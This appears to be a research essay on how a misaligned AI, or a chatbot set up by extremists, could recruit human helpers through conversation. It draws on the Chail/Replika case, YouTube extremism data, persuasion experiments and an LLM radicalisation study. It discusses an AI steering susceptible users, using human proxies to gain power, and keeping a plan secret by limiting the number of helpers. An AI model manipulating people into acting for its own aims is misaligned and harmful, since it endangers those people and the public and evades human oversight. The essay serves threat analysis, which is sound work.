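The man who refused an antipsychotic did what the chatbot had advised, although his beliefs had hardly changed. A recruiter would care more about what people do than what they believe. A *recruitment threat model* describes how an AI system, or someone using one, could gain human helpers through conversation and use them to cause harm. The AI might be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and might need people to do things it can't do itself. Or it might be an ordinary chatbot that a criminal or an extremist group has set up to recruit people.

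Participants in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) said that bots which recruit for violent extremism already exist. They said malign actors run some of them, while others recruit inadvertently, through sycophantic models that encourage harmful decisions. Their testimony doesn't show how many people such bots have recruited.

An AI that could only amplify could not talk a firmly unwilling person into helping it. How much protection that gives depends on how many people are already nearly willing, and on whether their aims would be useful to the AI.

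### A few people out of a billion

A political campaign has to persuade a lot of ordinary people, but an AI recruiter needs only a few helpers. It can look for people who are already receptive instead of trying to change the minds of those who aren't. The average effect in a persuasion experiment is therefore a poor guide to the danger of AI recruitment.

Some rough arithmetic shows why small rates matter. If a billion people use chatbots and 1 in 10,000 of them develops AI psychosis each year (the rate Scott Alexander estimated from his survey of blog readers), that makes 100,000 people a year. If 1% of them acted on an AI's behalf, it would have 1,000 helpers.

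Alexander's rate is rough, and his readers' friends may not resemble the world's chatbot users. His strict rate of 1 in 100,000 would give 100 helpers instead. But both rates come from chatbots that nobody had set up to recruit people, and a deliberate attempt might recruit more.

The 1% is pure assumption. A helper has to be willing to act, want something that serves the recruiter, and be capable of doing it. Suppose a tenth of the 100,000 were willing to act, a twentieth of those wanted something useful to the recruiter, and a fifth of those were capable. That would leave 100 people. If only one in a thousand of the willing wanted something useful, it would leave two. So a low rate of delusion doesn't rule out the threat, but this arithmetic can't establish that the threat is likely.

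Slightly raising people's readiness to act can also make rare behaviour much more common. One participant in the study of trust and safety worried that bots might "lower the threshold" for taking a particular action. If people's readiness to commit some drastic act followed a normal distribution, and only those more than four standard deviations above the average committed it, about 32 people in a million would do so. If chatbots then raised everyone's readiness by half a standard deviation, everyone who started more than 3.5 above the average would act, or about 233 in a million. Even a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation would increase the original number by about half, to 48.

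Everyone who newly acts in this example was already more extreme than 99.9% of the population, so the chatbot would only have amplified a predisposition. Even so, the larger push would produce seven times as many cases. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the real distribution may look quite different and most users will never discuss such an act with a chatbot.

### What Chail intended before he used Replika

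Jaswant Singh Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder, is the obvious example of someone a chatbot encouraged towards violence. The sentencing judge had to decide what Chail had intended and when, because Chail's responsibility depended on it. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) draws on Chail's journal, his messages and six days of psychiatric evidence.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
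| Early in the year | Chail plans to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre |
| February to April | He applies to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, in some cases to get closer to the royal family |
| September | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates Sarai |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
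| 11 December | Sarai says that his purpose is to live |
| 17 December | He tells Sarai that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 22 December | Sarai reassures him about acting earlier than planned, and he books a train to Windsor |
| 25 December | Police arrest him in the castle grounds |

The chatbot did not give Chail the plan. When he first opened the app, he had been planning the attack for most of a year and had owned the crossbow for 23 days. The judge found that the idea of killing the Queen also came before his mental illness, since he became psychotic in September at the earliest. Because Chail started preparing before he used the chatbot, John Torous is not quite right to say that it helped move the plan from idea to action.

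The chatbot may still have strengthened his resolve. RTÉ reported from the court that he swore Sarai to secrecy before naming his target, and that Sarai said it thought he could do it, "even if she's at Windsor". Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether he was psychotic both thought such replies might have influenced him. Dr Brown, who treated him, said a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been especially vulnerable to encouragement. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, thought the app's supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions.

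Neither could say whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without it. In a farewell email that never reached his sister, he wrote that he didn't think much could have stopped him. But he told Dr Brown that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motivation, and he could hardly have had that motive in the same form before December. The motive was still partly his own, because he had imagined a female companion since childhood and believed that she and the chatbot were the same person.

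The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. Chail told the police that while he was hiding in the grounds he remembered being told his purpose was to live, and decided to give himself up. He had an obvious interest in saying he had changed his mind, but the judge accepted the explanation. Over three weeks, Sarai had supported both his wish to kill and whatever wish he had to survive. It had no aim of its own, so a recruiter could not have relied on it to produce an assassin.

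### The audience for extremist videos

People had a similar argument about whether YouTube's recommendations were leading ordinary viewers down "rabbit holes" towards extremism. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, tested this with 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension in the second half of 2020. The extension recorded which videos they watched and which ones YouTube recommended. Of these participants, 851 had also answered a 2018 survey about their attitudes to women and race.

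Only 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6%, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. With so few people, the exact share is very uncertain. Participants' hostility to women in 2018 strongly predicted how much they watched. In the researchers' statistical model, expected viewing of extremist channels rises from about five seconds a week at the lowest score for hostile sexism to 51 minutes at the highest, though these estimates also have wide margins of error.

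Chen and colleagues counted a rabbit hole whenever someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and didn't already subscribe to any channel of that type. This happened at least once to 3% of participants, and 1% reached an extremist channel this way. People who already subscribed to an extremist channel accounted for about 85% of all views of extremist videos.

These results count against the idea that YouTube's recommendations were drawing large numbers of ordinary people into extremism in 2020, but they don't fully clear the company. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, and they may have done more harm before then. Some viewers may have picked up their resentment from YouTube before they answered the 2018 survey, in which case what looks like a predisposition would be an effect of the site. YouTube also continued to host the channels and helped them make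 money from their audience. A low rate can still affect a lot of people, since 1% of 100 million viewers would be a million, although watching one extremist video is a long way from becoming an extremist.

An extremist recruiter would welcome an audience made up mostly of resentful people, because they are the people recruiters want. Many of them had found the channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. A platform can therefore be useful for recruitment even when most of its viewers are quite safe.

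The comparison has limits. Chen and colleagues measured what people watched, not what they later believed or did offline. The people who make extremist videos also want something from their viewers, whereas a sycophantic chatbot promotes no cause unless its user has one or somebody gives it one.

### Helpers in a crisis

People who are losing touch with reality would make poor recruits for a task that had to be done quietly and on time. Chail sent a video announcing his intention to his sister and about thirty other people, and surrendered four minutes later. Allan Brooks reported his supposed discovery to the National Security Agency. Micky Small stopped believing her chatbot when the second meeting it had promised didn't happen.

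Having more helpers makes secrecy harder. If each of 1,000 helpers had an independent 1% chance of telling somebody who took it seriously, the chance that none would do so would be about 0.004%. With ten helpers, it would be about 90%. So a recruiter with a secret plan might be better off with ten people than with a thousand. A company can also monitor conversations with its chatbot as they happen, and investigators can read the record afterwards.

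But some people aren't noticed in time. Chail hid his plan for months and told his family he was going to train with the Royal Marines. He wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. His behaviour became obvious only once he was inside the castle grounds. People can also act for a chatbot without being in crisis. Lopez thinks most of the Reddit users who spread their personas' texts weren't psychotic, and posting a text requires very little stability.

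Friends and family can interrupt the process. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people went along with a unanimous group's wrong answer about a third of the time, but only 5 to 10% of the time if one other person disagreed. Disagreement may have less effect when someone has trusted a chatbot for months, as Brooks's brother found, and it can't help if the person keeps the conversation secret, as Chail did. Secrecy and isolation would therefore be more worrying signs than an odd belief that someone discusses openly.

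Chatbots that endorse fewer delusions should help too. Some newer models endorse far fewer than GPT-4o did, though others still endorse them often. If all the major companies managed this, accidental cases like Chail's should become rarer. It would do less against deliberate recruitment, because a recruiter who wanted an agreeable model could choose an older one or one without safeguards. But the recruiter would then have to get people to use it, and would lose the enormous audience that makes the arithmetic alarming. A misaligned AI that a major company had already released would have that audience, and its developers couldn't assume that the safeguards they had trained into it would work.

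### Arguments about how soon it could happen

Writers on the forum LessWrong disagree about how seriously to take this. One sceptical literature review there rates extreme persuasion an unlikely threat for now. It discusses an experiment in which Google DeepMind randomly assigned more than 10,000 people either to talk to a persuasive AI or to read information on cards. The AI generally changed beliefs more than the cards did. But according to the review, the only robust change in behaviour involving money was that people became slightly more willing to put about a dollar of bonus money into a fictional investment.

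Others expect AI to surpass nearly all humans at persuasion fairly soon, partly because training rewards answers that people find convincing, and raters can't always tell a convincing answer from a correct one. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI wouldn't have to be much better than humans. Some people have gained enormous power with only human abilities, and an AI could back several human proxies and keep supporting those who made progress. The post argues that "AI psychosis" already shows that existing chatbots can get some adults to act against their own interests. It concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that smarter models will affect healthier people as well.

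It also argues that an AI probably wouldn't need many helpers, since one person in the right position, such as the head of an AI company, could be worth more than a crowd. This fits badly with the evidence from delusions, because selection works when the recruiter doesn't mind who helps. If 1 in 10,000 people are susceptible, a group of 1,000 people with some rare kind of access would be expected to include only 0.1 susceptible people. An AI that could only amplify would depend on someone in that group already leaning the right way. To win over a particular person, it would probably need to be able to persuade someone who didn't already lean that way.

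Commenters on the post raise other doubts. One suggests that evolution has optimised humans much more for persuasion than for mathematics, so AI may overtake us in persuasion later than in mathematics. Another has the impression that people with the most useful technical skills rarely become attached to chatbots. If that is right, an AI would have fewer capable helpers than the number of susceptible people suggests. The post's writer also doesn't expect an AI to take power through human proxies, and imagines there are far quicker ways.

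Newer evidence favours those who expect AI to be strongly persuasive. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) summarises four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, from institutions including Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans on policy questions and on how much money to give to charity. Human experts could match them only when the researchers artificially constrained the AI.

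This makes it hard to argue that AI's only advantage is talking to more people, and suggests that current systems can do more than amplify, at least on questions where people are open to argument. But most people already approve of donating to charity, and asking for a donation is very different from asking for help with a crime. The sceptics are right that nobody has shown an AI reliably getting ordinary people to do something dangerous, though their evidence is less informative about the rare person who is nearly ready to do it anyway.

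### Whether amplification can be steered

If a chatbot can only strengthen what its users already want, it can recruit only people whose aims happen to suit it. This is the best objection to the idea that amplification is enough for recruitment. Chail wanted to kill the Queen, so he would have been no use to an AI with some other purpose. In the arithmetic above, that condition alone cut the number of helpers from 100 to two. It therefore matters more whether an AI can steer amplification towards an end the user didn't choose than how strongly it can amplify.

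The delusion cases are weak evidence that an AI that can only amplify can still recruit people, because the chatbots often suggested how users could get what they wanted. Small wanted to meet a soulmate, and ChatGPT chose the beach and the time. Brooks wanted to have done something important, and ChatGPT told him to warn the authorities. Both did something specific that a chatbot had proposed, which is what a recruiter would want from a helper. But the proposals fit what they already wanted, and Small stopped cooperating when the promised reward failed to appear. They might not have acted on a proposal that served only the recruiter.

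Chail had at least two conflicting impulses, and Sarai supported each when he expressed it. Most people have many hopes and grievances, some of them in conflict. A system that consistently supported one and discouraged the rest would still only be amplifying, but it would have some control over the outcome. That control would be limited to aims the person already had, and we don't know how much difference it would make.

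The closest experiment used AI systems in place of people. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, had a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, play 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American social survey. A second copy of the model talked to each character for 30 turns and tried to make one of the character's beliefs more extreme. Depending on the condition, this was a belief the character considered important or one it considered unimportant, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. In control conversations, the second copy discussed the same belief neutrally.

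Every five turns, the researchers asked each character how important the belief was to it, how it felt about people who agreed or disagreed, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violence. Both kinds of conversation made the characters more extreme than their controls. The effect was larger for important beliefs on all six measures. Part of that difference existed before the second copy had tried to influence anyone, but the difference grew as the conversations went on.

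When the conversation strengthened an important belief, answers about a closely related belief changed along with it, while answers about an unimportant belief stayed low and fairly stable. The related beliefs were very close to the important ones. For example, one character's important belief was that retirement improves people's lives, and the related one was that quieter evenings make for a more peaceful family routine. If people responded similarly, a recruiter could amplify a person's existing aims to lead them somewhat beyond those aims, but not to an unrelated cause.

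We can't assume that people would respond as the model did. A language model playing a character has no money to lose and no prison sentence to fear, so its stated willingness to go to war is very weak evidence about anyone's behaviour. The second copy also aimed only to make the chosen belief more extreme. Seckin and colleagues measured the effect on a neighbouring belief, but nobody in the experiment was trying to use the chosen belief to reach a goal selected in advance.

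Experiments with people are closer to steering in one respect, because the researchers chose which side the chatbot argued. But in Costello and colleagues' fourth study, chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it without clearly making people more willing to post about it. The donations Clark describes are better evidence that an AI can influence behaviour as well as opinion, but they don't show whether it can turn a strong feeling about one thing into action on another.

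Researchers could test this with harmless goals. They could ask volunteers how much they care about various charities, then randomly assign each person a chatbot that supports a charity they already favour, one with a related purpose, or one they have no interest in. A control group would talk to a chatbot about something else. Several weeks later, the researchers would check how much time or money each person had given. If the chatbots affected only giving to charities that people already favoured, an AI that can only amplify would have to find helpers who shared its aims. If they also affected giving to related charities, the AI could recruit people with similar aims too, and there are presumably many more of them.
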